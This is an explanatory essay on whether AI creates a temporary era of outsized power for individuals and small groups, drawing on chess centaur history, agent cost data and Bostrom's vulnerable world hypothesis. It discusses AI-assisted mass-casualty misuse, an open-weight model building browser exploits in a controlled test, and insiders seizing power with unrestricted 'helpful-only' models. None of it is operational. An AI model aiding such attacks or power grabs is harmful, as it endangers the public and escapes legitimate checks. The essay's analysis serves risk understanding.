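# Will AI create a temporary era of outsized power for lone individuals and small groups?

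## What the claim means and how individual power can be compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does work that people used to hire others to do, such as writing software or analysing data. Until recently, large projects required large organisations, so a lone person or a small group (a handful to a few dozen people without a large organisation's staff) had only modest power compared with companies and states. Some writers expect AI to reduce this dependence on large organisations. They foresee a period, after AI becomes capable and before AI-run institutions dominate, when one person or a small team can do far more good or harm than before or after.

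Leverage here means what one person or small group can achieve compared with what large organisations can achieve at the same time. The claim that AI gives individuals a temporary advantage has three parts, each of which could be wrong separately: the leverage of people outside institutions rises when capable AI arrives, peaks, and falls once institutions use AI fully. If companies and governments gain from AI as quickly as individuals do, leverage doesn't rise. If it rises and stays high, the gain is real but not temporary. The rise can be tested fairly directly with evidence from 2026. The predicted fall is harder to test because it is still in the future, so the evidence for it has to come from past technologies and the economics of AI labour.

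Writers hold roughly four positions. Supporters of the temporary-advantage claim think that ordinary people gain most from AI now but may lose that edge once money buys much better AI. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy takes a similar view in *Power to the people*. Others expect small groups to gain a lasting power to destroy, because AI will keep making destructive acts easier unless society takes countermeasures. Dario Amodei warns of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A third group thinks AI favours those who already control institutions, as *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work). A fourth group expects individual power to change slowly, because diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else, requires new habits and new ways of organising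 work.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A person could believe both that AI permanently strengthens lone attackers and that it entrenches governments, because the two beliefs concern different people and different kinds of power.

### Whose power, and power to do what

A small group could be three hobbyists who rent an AI service or three executives of an AI company. Insiders, like the executives, command an institution's resources, which might be a company's computers or a state's army. Outsiders, like the hobbyists, have only what the public can buy or download. Qureshi, introducing an interview on AI and the concentration of power, describes a small group of insiders whose AI is so powerful that elections, courts and strikes no longer restrain them.

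Insiders can also use AI models that aren't for sale. In *AI-enabled power grabs*, the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours recommends that AI companies restrict their own staff's access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. If a few executives used their company's models to seize power, a small group would have become enormously powerful, but this would not support the temporary-advantage claim, which is about outsiders.

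The claim also depends on whether power is absolute or relative. Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, predicts that small teams will do what once took much larger ones, while larger teams may do things no team has done before, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output*. If both predictions hold, small teams will gain absolute power, but their power relative to larger teams could rise or fall.

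What people do with power needs separating too. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into five forms: economic, epistemic (control of data and information systems), narrative, authoritative and physical. For the question of individuals against institutions, a coarser division by purpose is more useful:

- Power to build is the ability to make things others value, such as a program, a company or a scientific result.
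- Power to harm is the ability to damage people or what they depend on. When someone deliberately instructs an AI system to do this against its developer's wishes, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call it misuse.
- Power to rule is the ability to make others obey, and to keep them obeying.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, points out that states have depended on soldiers, police and officials who were willing to serve, and on taxpayers who were willing to pay. An outsider with a good AI subscription has none of these people. Ball worries that machines could replace them, which would help whoever already controls the state. So AI could greatly increase one person's power to build a product without increasing their power to rule. Amodei similarly distinguishes between harms, treating destruction as a risk from individuals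 and small groups, and the seizure of power as a risk mainly from larger, established actors.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The case for a change in leverage rests mostly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or command line. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which people's access to agents can differ: whether they have any, how good their agents are, and how many they can run. The difference in number is easy to overlook because a student and a bank may use the same model.

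EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's own estimates of agents' success rates in October. Without human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published earlier, in September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

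By mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This measures only how long the agents ran, and an hour of agent work may be worth more or less than an hour of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day. An outsider can buy the same agents, but would need about $2.5 million a year to match even the $7,000 level, whereas the company pays for its researchers' use.

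### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic of the claim. It compares the output of a single person with that of a firm of 1,000, measured in units of one ordinary worker's output.

| Stage | One person | The firm | Person to firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Capable AI arrives | 1 + 20 = 21 | 1,000 + 30% = 1,300 | about 1 to 62 |
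| The firm uses AI fully | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1,000 + 200,000 = 201,000 | about 1 to 3,900 |

When capable AI arrives, the person's leverage relative to the firm grows about sixteenfold because the firm's output is assumed to rise by only 30%. If the firm had put 20 AI workers beside each of its employees, it would have produced 21,000 against the person's 21, and the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1,000. The rise therefore depends on firms being slow to adopt AI. There is some reason to think they are. In *AI and the Age of Individual Empowerment*, Kantrowitz (2026) describes corporate projects that stall on bureaucratic habits and security worries while individuals just start using the tools, though he acknowledges that firms may catch up.

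The fall comes from a different assumption, that the firm can both pay for and use 200,000 AI workers, or 200 for each employee, compared with the individual's 50. If the firm had only matched the individual at 50 per head, the ratio would have returned to its starting point of 1 to 1,000. The individual falls below that point only if the firm can buy more AI per head than the individual can. Even then, the individual in the last row produces 51 times as much as before AI, so their absolute power has risen greatly even though their leverage has dropped to about a quarter of what it was.

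A firm with 200,000 AI workers is plausible. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. It is less clear how many an individual could afford. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which could leave individuals bidding against firms for the best models.

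### What would keep the ratio high

The last row of the table also holds only if the firm's 200,000th AI worker is as useful as its first. Suppose instead that the output of a pool of AI workers grows with the square root of its size, so that four times as many produce only twice as much. The individual's 50 are then worth about 7 ordinary workers, and the firm's 200,000 about 447. Counting the humans too, the ratio becomes 8 to 1,447, or about 1 to 180, which is far better for the individual than the 1 to 1,000 before AI.

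Diminishing returns narrow the gap between the individual and the firm only if the firm's agents all work on the same problem. If the firm has 1,000 separate problems and gives each employee 200 agents, the square-root rule applies to each group of 200, and the ratio is about 1 to 1,900. Diminishing returns therefore help the individual most in fields with a limited amount of useful work.

Researchers at MIT have worked out a related argument about the quality of models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and which falls with computing power C according to

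loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

where L₀ is a floor that no model can get below and α is about 0.155. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both developers, so the small one's effective computing power still grows about 3.9-fold a year, against 14-fold for the large one. The large developer pulls ahead at first. But each further multiplication of computing power buys a smaller improvement, and with these figures the gap peaks a little over three years after the small budget was itself enough for a leading model. After that it shrinks towards zero.

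This is nearly the reverse of the temporary-advantage claim, because here the big spender's lead is temporary. MIT's Sloan School of Management reports that the researchers see this lead as a brief "governance window" in which regulators could prepare for powerful AI to become available to everyone.

Whether the gap closes depends on what one measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that it always closes when the measure has a ceiling, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. For a measure with no ceiling, and under mild conditions on its growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow. In chess, for example, a small budget is enough to beat humans, since a cheap phone can now beat any world champion, but a stronger engine will still beat the phone. Where only the winner gets paid, even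 a tiny lead can secure the whole prize.

Their proofs also concern how well models perform on a task, and Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens to economic returns when a rich actor runs more AI on more tasks, as the firm with 200,000 AI workers does. Equal access to good models would narrow the gap in quality but not the gap in quantity, and quantity may matter more for the power to build.

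### Why harm does not follow the ratio

A builder who produces a thousandth of a rival's output usually has at most a thousandth of the rival's effect. But an attacker can beat a defender who produces a thousand times as much, because the defender has to protect every entrance and the attacker needs only one open entrance.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users. The model worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received, so the experiment shows how cheaply an attacker can exploit the delay before an update arrives. Nobody was harmed, but many outsiders can afford $1,000, and no firm can withdraw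 a model that people have already downloaded.

Some kinds of harm also have a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues note that once an AI system can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, further improvement may add little to the danger. A large organisation's better model does not remove that danger, so an outsider's power to harm could stay high long after their power to build had declined. They do not think all harm works this way. The number of targets an attacker can hit, or the speed of adapting to an active defender, may keep increasing with resources, so better-funded attackers would keep an advantage on those measures.

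Defenders can also use AI. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with a dangerous tool finds nothing to use it on. The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily attackers succeed when both sides invest and both have the technology. This balance can differ between fields. Amodei expects defenders to have a better chance of keeping up in computer security than in biology, where a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach large numbers of people.

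## The case for a temporary individual advantage

Supporters of the temporary-advantage claim have to explain why firms would be slower than individuals to benefit from AI. Karpathy offered an explanation in April 2025, suggesting that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seemed to have reversed the usual order in which technology spreads. Governments and armies usually get a powerful technology first, then corporations, and ordinary people last, because new technology tends to be scarce, expensive and hard to use. Electricity, computers and GPS all spread this way. But ChatGPT already had 400 million weekly users and anyone could use it cheaply or for free, while he thought the benefits to corporations and governments were "a lot more muted".

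### Why firms might gain less

Karpathy argues that LLMs help individuals more than organisations, mainly because they are nearly expert in a great many fields but not deeply reliable in any. An organisation can already employ engineers, lawyers, analysts and marketers together. An LLM makes each of them somewhat faster, so the organisation gets a bit better at things it could already do. An individual is usually expert in one thing at most, and with an LLM can write a simple app or make sense of a contract for the first time.

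Suppose a project needs ten kinds of expertise and is only as good as its weakest part. A person who scores 9 out of 10 in one field and 1 in the rest produces work that scores 1, while a firm with one such expert in each field produces work that scores 9. An AI system that scores 6 in everything lifts the person from 1 to 6 and leaves the firm at 9. If AI later scores 9 in everything, the person matches the firm in quality. So this part of the argument gives no reason for the individual's advantage to end, because better AI only strengthens it.

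Karpathy's other reasons are complexity and inertia. Firms have to fit AI into old software, security rules and regulation. An employee who trusts one badly wrong answer could lose their job. Firms must also retrain staff and get past office politics. These obstacles should weaken as models make fewer mistakes and firms reorganise, which is a reason to expect firms to catch up.

Whether firms pull ahead depends on whether they can buy better AI than individuals can. "Money can't buy better ChatGPT," Karpathy wrote, since Bill Gates was using the same model as everyone else. He doubted that this would last. Spending matters more when developers train larger models, let a model work longer on each answer, or run many copies and combine the results. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, has the opposite effect because it makes good models cheap. But "the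 moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT, things change", Karpathy wrote. Large organisations would buy more intelligence, and rich parents would buy their children better AI tutors than other parents could afford.

That condition already looks weaker than it did in April 2025. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) also argues that AI empowers individuals, but predicts that AI's usefulness "will scale directly with compute power". A typical power user of ChatGPT already uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. OpenAI sells computing power, so it has an interest in this prediction, and heavy use doesn't prove better results. Many people could also afford seven times the typical usage, but not the daily budgets of the OpenAI researchers who use the most.

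Kantrowitz, writing in January 2026, adds that individuals move faster partly because they decide for themselves whether to change their habits, tend to work with a small amount of well-chosen data, and can spot an AI system's mistakes in their own field. Someone with a folder of spreadsheets can have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a dashboard from them without waiting for an employer's official project. Kantrowitz expects people who master such tools to outpace their colleagues and their employers.

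Many of these individuals are employees, though, which complicates the argument. If a worker builds a prototype and the employer adopts it, the worker has helped the firm catch up. Something similar can happen with outsiders. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* describes the rise of OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents on one's own computer. Founded by Peter Steinberger, it became the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta and other technology firms restricted or banned it for security reasons, the kind of caution Karpathy had in mind. Then OpenAI hired Steinberger. In this case an institution acquired an individual's advantage almost as soon as it appeared, but a single case can't settle how gains divide between people and firms, which requires adoption and spending data.

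### The centaur phase and its chess precedent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said software engineering was in its "centaur phase" in a February 2026 podcast interview, The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don't Know if the Models Are Conscious’*. Chess players use "centaur" for a human and a computer playing as a team. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, Amodei expects AI to do part of the engineer's job and then all of it, with engineers moving up to supervise. Demand for engineers may even rise during this phase, but he thinks the phase may be "very brief" and worries about what follows.

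Amodei's precedent is chess. He said that after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, there was an era of perhaps 15 or 20 years in which a human checking a computer's moves could beat any human or computer alone. That era would have ended between about 2012 and 2017. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reported this duration as a date, "15 to 20 years ago", so the tournament records are worth checking.

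In 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls hoping for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

Freestyle tournaments went further and allowed any kind of help. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big one, in June 2005. Four days earlier, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398, as much as 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. Under the standard rating formula, a player 1,000 points weaker can expect about one point from every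 300 games. In the final, the amateurs won 2½ to 1½ against a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own. Money hadn't helped much either. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports the early exit of Hydra, a chess computer with up to 32 processors and specially built hardware.

The winners used three ordinary computers. They describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, split the analysis between themselves, and compared evaluations from different chess engines. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of engine games before using it in the final, and later in that game they rejected a move that almost every engine ranked first.

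This differs from Karpathy's picture of ordinary people doing adequate work in fields they don't know. Cramton and Stephen were amateurs at chess but experts at using chess engines, a skill most grandmasters had not yet learned. That kind of advantage lasts until others learn the skill.

Better-equipped rivals soon arrived. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists a team with Hydra as the winner of the second event, in April 2006, and a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, as the winner of the third. A two-man team won the fourth, so small groups could still win. Nickel notes in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that nobody could buy Hydra and that the 2005 champions "couldn't keep it up". But one of them reached the fourth final under another name, and ChessBase lists Cramton among the qualifiers for the eighth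 event, alongside several people connected with Rybka.

### When human help stopped adding strength

In June 2007, a chess engine running alone on 32 processors won the main stage of the sixth freestyle event without losing a game. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that it came sixth out of ten in the final three weeks later, behind Rajlich's team and other centaurs (humans playing with engines). Its first opponent in the final steered it into a prepared opening, where it failed to foresee a sacrifice several moves ahead. But these results can overstate the human contribution, since the fourth-placed entrant let an engine play seven of its nine games alone.

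The evidence on move quality is also mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares about 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by engines alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's. Their average error was slightly larger than the engines', but many of the engines' best results came from matches with much more thinking time.

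By 2014 the human contribution was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the results after 18 of 29 rounds of a tournament in which entrants could play as centaurs or leave the game to an engine:

| Centaurs against | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engines | 24 | 59 | 13 |
| A private engine on powerful hardware | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| All other engines | 20 | 37 | 9 |

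The centaurs' overall score, 53½ to 42½, corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points. If the two sides had been equally strong, chance would have produced a gap of 24 wins to 13, in either direction, about one time in ten. The centaurs also had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They had no advantage against the private engine. In a 2017 freestyle event, 89% of games were draws, according to *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a post by the player Ozymandias.

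Human help seems to have remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move. The world correspondence champion Jon Edwards dates the change to around 2021. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says he could still beat opponents by out-researching them until neural-network engines became strong. He won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with twelve more wins than losses. But the trend toward draws may have begun before those engines, because by early 2017 a preliminary group of the German correspondence championship had already finished with every game drawn.

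Amodei's estimate therefore fits games that last an hour or two, but it is several years too early for correspondence chess. The records also don't show engines starting to beat centaurs regularly. The centaur era ended when humans could add almost nothing to the engine's play. A human can always play the engine's move, so a careful centaur should never be much weaker than the engine. The human can still lose time, or lose a game through an operating mistake, and Nickel lists both among the centaur's weaknesses.

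### What chess leaves out

Chess is a poor model of an economy in at least one way, because each side plays on only one board. A rich sponsor can put 64 processors into a game but can't play a thousand games at once and keep all the winnings. A company can do roughly the equivalent by using AI on a thousand products. Chess therefore probably understates what money can buy and overstates how long individuals could hold out against institutions.

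Other differences from chess could keep the human useful for longer. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner, so programmers can test an engine over huge numbers of games, but a software project may fail because the customer asked for the wrong thing. In the same interview, Amodei says that chess leaves a lot of room for ever greater intelligence, while in the real world someone has to run the experiment or get the medicine approved. He also expects AI's abilities to advance faster than its use because a large bank, for example, takes time to change how it works. These delays could prolong the need for people without helping individuals in particular, since a large bank has staff and lawyers that an individual lacks.

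The comparison with chess fails almost completely for politics, because a ruler depends on other people's obedience and a chess player does not. Chess provides some evidence about how long a human adds value to a machine at a well-defined task, but this is relevant at most to the power to build things.

### Two ways the period could end

The individual's advantage could end because institutions buy more and better AI, or because AI no longer needs the person. Karpathy's warning about money concerns the first possibility, while Amodei's centaur phase ends with the second. The two could happen years apart and would benefit different people, though people who quote Karpathy and Amodei together tend to treat them as one event.

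Institutions could overtake individuals while AI still needs human direction. When this happens would depend on how much extra performance money buys and how soon organisations learn to spend it well. Firms, governments and rich individuals would gain, while outsiders with small budgets would fall behind. People who are good at directing AI would also gain, because institutions would compete to hire them, as OpenAI did with Steinberger.

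If AI stops needing direction, skilled people would lose their advantage too, whether they work for themselves or for a firm. That would happen once AI alone does as well as AI with a person. OpenAI's success rates for unaided agents suggest that AI had not reached that point in research work in October 2026. The advantage would then go to whoever owns the AI or can pay to run it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that ambition would also lose its force. But an individual with some money also owns capital, and could run a business that needs no staff.

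The two changes also affect each other, because human attention limits how much AI anyone can use while agents need supervision. Suppose one person can supervise 20 agents. A bank with 10,000 employees can then use at most 200,000 agents, or 20 per employee, however much money it has. Once the centaur phase ends and agents need no supervision, the bank could run as many as it can afford, while a student who can afford only 20 would still have 20.

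Fully independent agents would remove the same limit for individuals, however. If large firms were still restricting AI tools for security reasons when such agents arrived, a person with a moderate budget could run hundreds of them while the firms debated their policies. In that case, individual leverage would peak after the centaur phase, even though human skill would matter little by then. The length of the centaur phase is therefore a weak guide to how long individuals will have an advantage over institutions.

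### An advantage over whom?

Tools that everyone has give nobody an edge. If anyone can make a good budgeting app in a weekend with an AI agent, thousands of people will, and few of them will earn much. Something similar happened in freestyle chess. In the 2014 tournament, 72.5% of the games between centaurs (humans playing with chess engines) were draws, and Nickel thought technical progress was making the players more equal.

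For now, the tools are cheap, but most people don't use them well, or at all. Axios quotes James Wang, a marketing director at the chip company Cerebras, who sees an unprecedented gap between the roughly one million people using coding agents and everyone else. Early users have an edge over other individuals, but it should shrink as more people learn to use the tools, much as the grandmasters learned to handle engines.

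Supporters can reply that their claim compares individuals with institutions. The thousands of app makers may each earn little and still together take the customers of a software company that used to charge for the same product. Individuals as a group would then have gained relative to the company, even though none of them had become powerful.

I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the claim less dramatic.

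## The case that small groups gain a lasting power to destroy

When many people have the same tool, competition limits how much power any of them gains by building things with it, but it doesn't limit the harm each can do. If a thousand people have the same dangerous tool, the public's safety depends on the most malicious of them. Several writers, most of them well before chatbots existed, concluded that technology would give individuals and small groups a power to destroy that states could not easily take back.

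### From connected individuals to dangerous knowledge

The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman popularised the phrase "super-empowered individuals" in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999). In an excerpt on BookBrowse, he describes globalisation as three balances of power, between states, between states and financial markets, and between states and individuals. He considered the third the newest, because open borders and computer networks now let people act on the world stage without going through a government or a company. Friedman called some of these people "quite angry" and others "quite wonderful", and counted Osama bin Laden among the angry and Jody Williams among the wonderful. Williams won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for a campaign against landmines and credited email for its success.

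After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the emphasis moved to angry individuals. Friedman, in *The Super-Story* (2002), recalls that in 1998 the United States fired 75 cruise missiles, at $1 million each, at one person, Osama bin Laden. But bin Laden was a millionaire with a global network, and Jody Williams, Friedman's other example, organised about 1,000 groups to campaign against landmines and needed governments to endorse the treaty banning them. Friedman's examples show that networks help one person coordinate many others, not that one person can do without them.

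In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that new technologies could give people destructive power without needing followers. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism can copy itself. Governments could not confine these technologies to secret laboratories, as they had done with nuclear research, because companies were developing them for good commercial reasons.

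Joy rejected the idea of building defensive "shields", expecting them to come too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. Joy instead proposed "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, and cited America's abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. Joy also thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. That hadn't happened by 2020, but the argument about biology doesn't depend on assemblers.

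In *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010), Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, imagined a graduate student in 2025 who secretly recreates an extinct virus and releases it. He borrowed the political scientist James Fearon's image of billions of people "walking around with nuclear weapons in their pockets" and called it only a little exaggerated. He predicted that by 2025, if not far sooner, society would probably have to confront individuals with the power to cause epidemics.

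The year 2025 passed without any known attack of this kind. Wittes had argued in advance that if the world got that far safely, it would be because attackers lacked imagination and technical sophistication, not because they lacked the opportunity. That distinction is a little too neat, since someone without the necessary sophistication doesn't have much opportunity. But his explanation does suggest that attackers lacked the necessary skill, which AI might supply.

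Wittes later developed the idea into a book, *The Future of Violence* (2015), with Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard. They ask how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". Their main concern is the bargain on which liberal states rest, in which people give up some liberty in return for the government's protection. The bargain loses its point if the government can't protect them. But Wittes and Blum say the power to defend is spreading to many people too, and Wittes had argued in 2010 that biotechnology empowers universities and companies as much as it does terrorists.

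The same technologies may also strengthen the state. In a review of *The Future of Violence* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the US Air Force officer Cameron Pringle suggests that people who fear their fellow citizens may tolerate more powerful police. But Pringle concludes that the balance is shifting dramatically toward the individual.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People can't put a ball back, because they can't "un-invent" a technology.

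Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment illustrates what a black ball might be like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

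Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government could have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Before long, somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Nobody chose the laws of physics that prevented this, so there is no guarantee that the next powerful discovery will be as difficult to use.

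Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop practically every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
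- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or the world's economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

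The hypothesis also covers dangers from states and accidents, but the danger from small groups depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks civilisation might not be in danger if five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device with a year's work, since most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make, in the same time, a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few more years. Only one group would have to succeed, and both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have tried to obtain such weapons.

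### Skill and the wish to kill

The apocalyptic residual is harmless as long as nobody in it has the means to act. Amodei argues that this has been roughly true until now, because killing on a huge scale takes both ability and motive, and few people have both. Someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a PhD, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality. They have a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may have the motive, but usually lacks the training and discipline.

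One exception was the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs and evaded capture for nearly 20 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. An AI system with near-expert knowledge of many fields would make such luck less reliable, because it could help a skilled attacker work in a more dangerous one.

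Amodei worries most about people with no relevant skill. He compares the help AI might give them to technical support that lasts for weeks or months, guiding them through a complicated process and fixing whatever goes wrong. A loner would then have a specialist's ability without the career or temperament that tended to keep people with that ability from wanting to do harm.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against this argument. Amodei replies that we should expect this if attacks are difficult, because only skilled people succeed at them, even if few skilled people want to try. He thinks school shootings, which require little ability, are a better guide to what would happen if skill stopped mattering. They show that some unskilled people want to kill, but someone who wants to kill classmates doesn't necessarily want to kill a million strangers.

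### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much could depend on the link between skill and motive. Suppose that 1 in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 people, is willing to commit mass murder on the largest possible scale, and that 1 in 10,000 people has the necessary skill. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, which means there is about an 8% chance that at least one such person exists. If AI then raises the skilled share to 1 in 100, the expected number is eight, and at least one almost certainly exists.

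If skill and motive are negatively correlated, so that willing people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the skill, the pre-AI expected number falls to 0.008. The number after AI depends on whether AI only makes everyone more capable or also removes the willing people's disadvantage.

| How likely willing people are to have the skill | Expected number with both, before AI | Expected number with both, after AI |
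|---|---|---|
| As likely as anyone else | 0.08 | 8 |
| A tenth as likely, both before and after AI | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| A tenth as likely before AI, as likely as anyone else after | 0.008 | 8 |

Amodei's argument corresponds to the bottom row. AI makes the skill 100 times more common in the population, but the expected number of dangerous people grows 1,000 times. If he is right about the correlation, the world has been safer than the simple calculation suggests, but that safety is also a worse guide to the future.

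Nobody knows how many people are willing. If the figure is 1 in a billion, there are only eight, and the expected number with both skill and willingness after AI is 0.08, the same as the top row gives for the world before AI. An error of that size in a single guess would cancel the whole effect of AI. The strength of the correlation is also unknown, as is the share of plots that the police would stop. Researchers can run trials to measure how much AI raises a novice's chance of completing a task, but they would have to multiply that result by several guesses, so the final estimate would also be a guess.

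The calculation also assumes that one person needs both qualities. But a group can recruit, and a charismatic leader with a murderous plan may persuade or trick a trained scientist into helping. The pre-AI figures are therefore probably too low for groups, and AI may add less to a group's abilities than to a loner's.

Eight capable attackers would not necessarily devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense either. His threshold for deaths is 15% of the world's population, or 1.2 billion of 8 billion people. If each of the eight killed a million people, the total would be 8 million, a catastrophe but less than 1% of that threshold. If each attacker could kill 1.5 million, all 800 willing people would have to succeed to reach it. Bostrom's hypothesis therefore requires either a weapon that almost anyone can use or one that kills far more people per attack. Amodei's case for taking the risk seriously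 requires neither, because he thinks a single attack that killed millions would justify strong measures.

### Whether ability would lead to use

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard anyone raise, is that bad actors might not use AI for mass killing even if they could. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Preparing one might also take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that. Amodei adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no change in technology explains the shift.

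He nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". If murderers follow fashions, the fashion can change for any reason or none. Bostrom similarly expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would show everyone that the option existed. Ideological terrorists can also be patient, as the 11 September hijackers were. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about small risks that add up over millions of people and several years.

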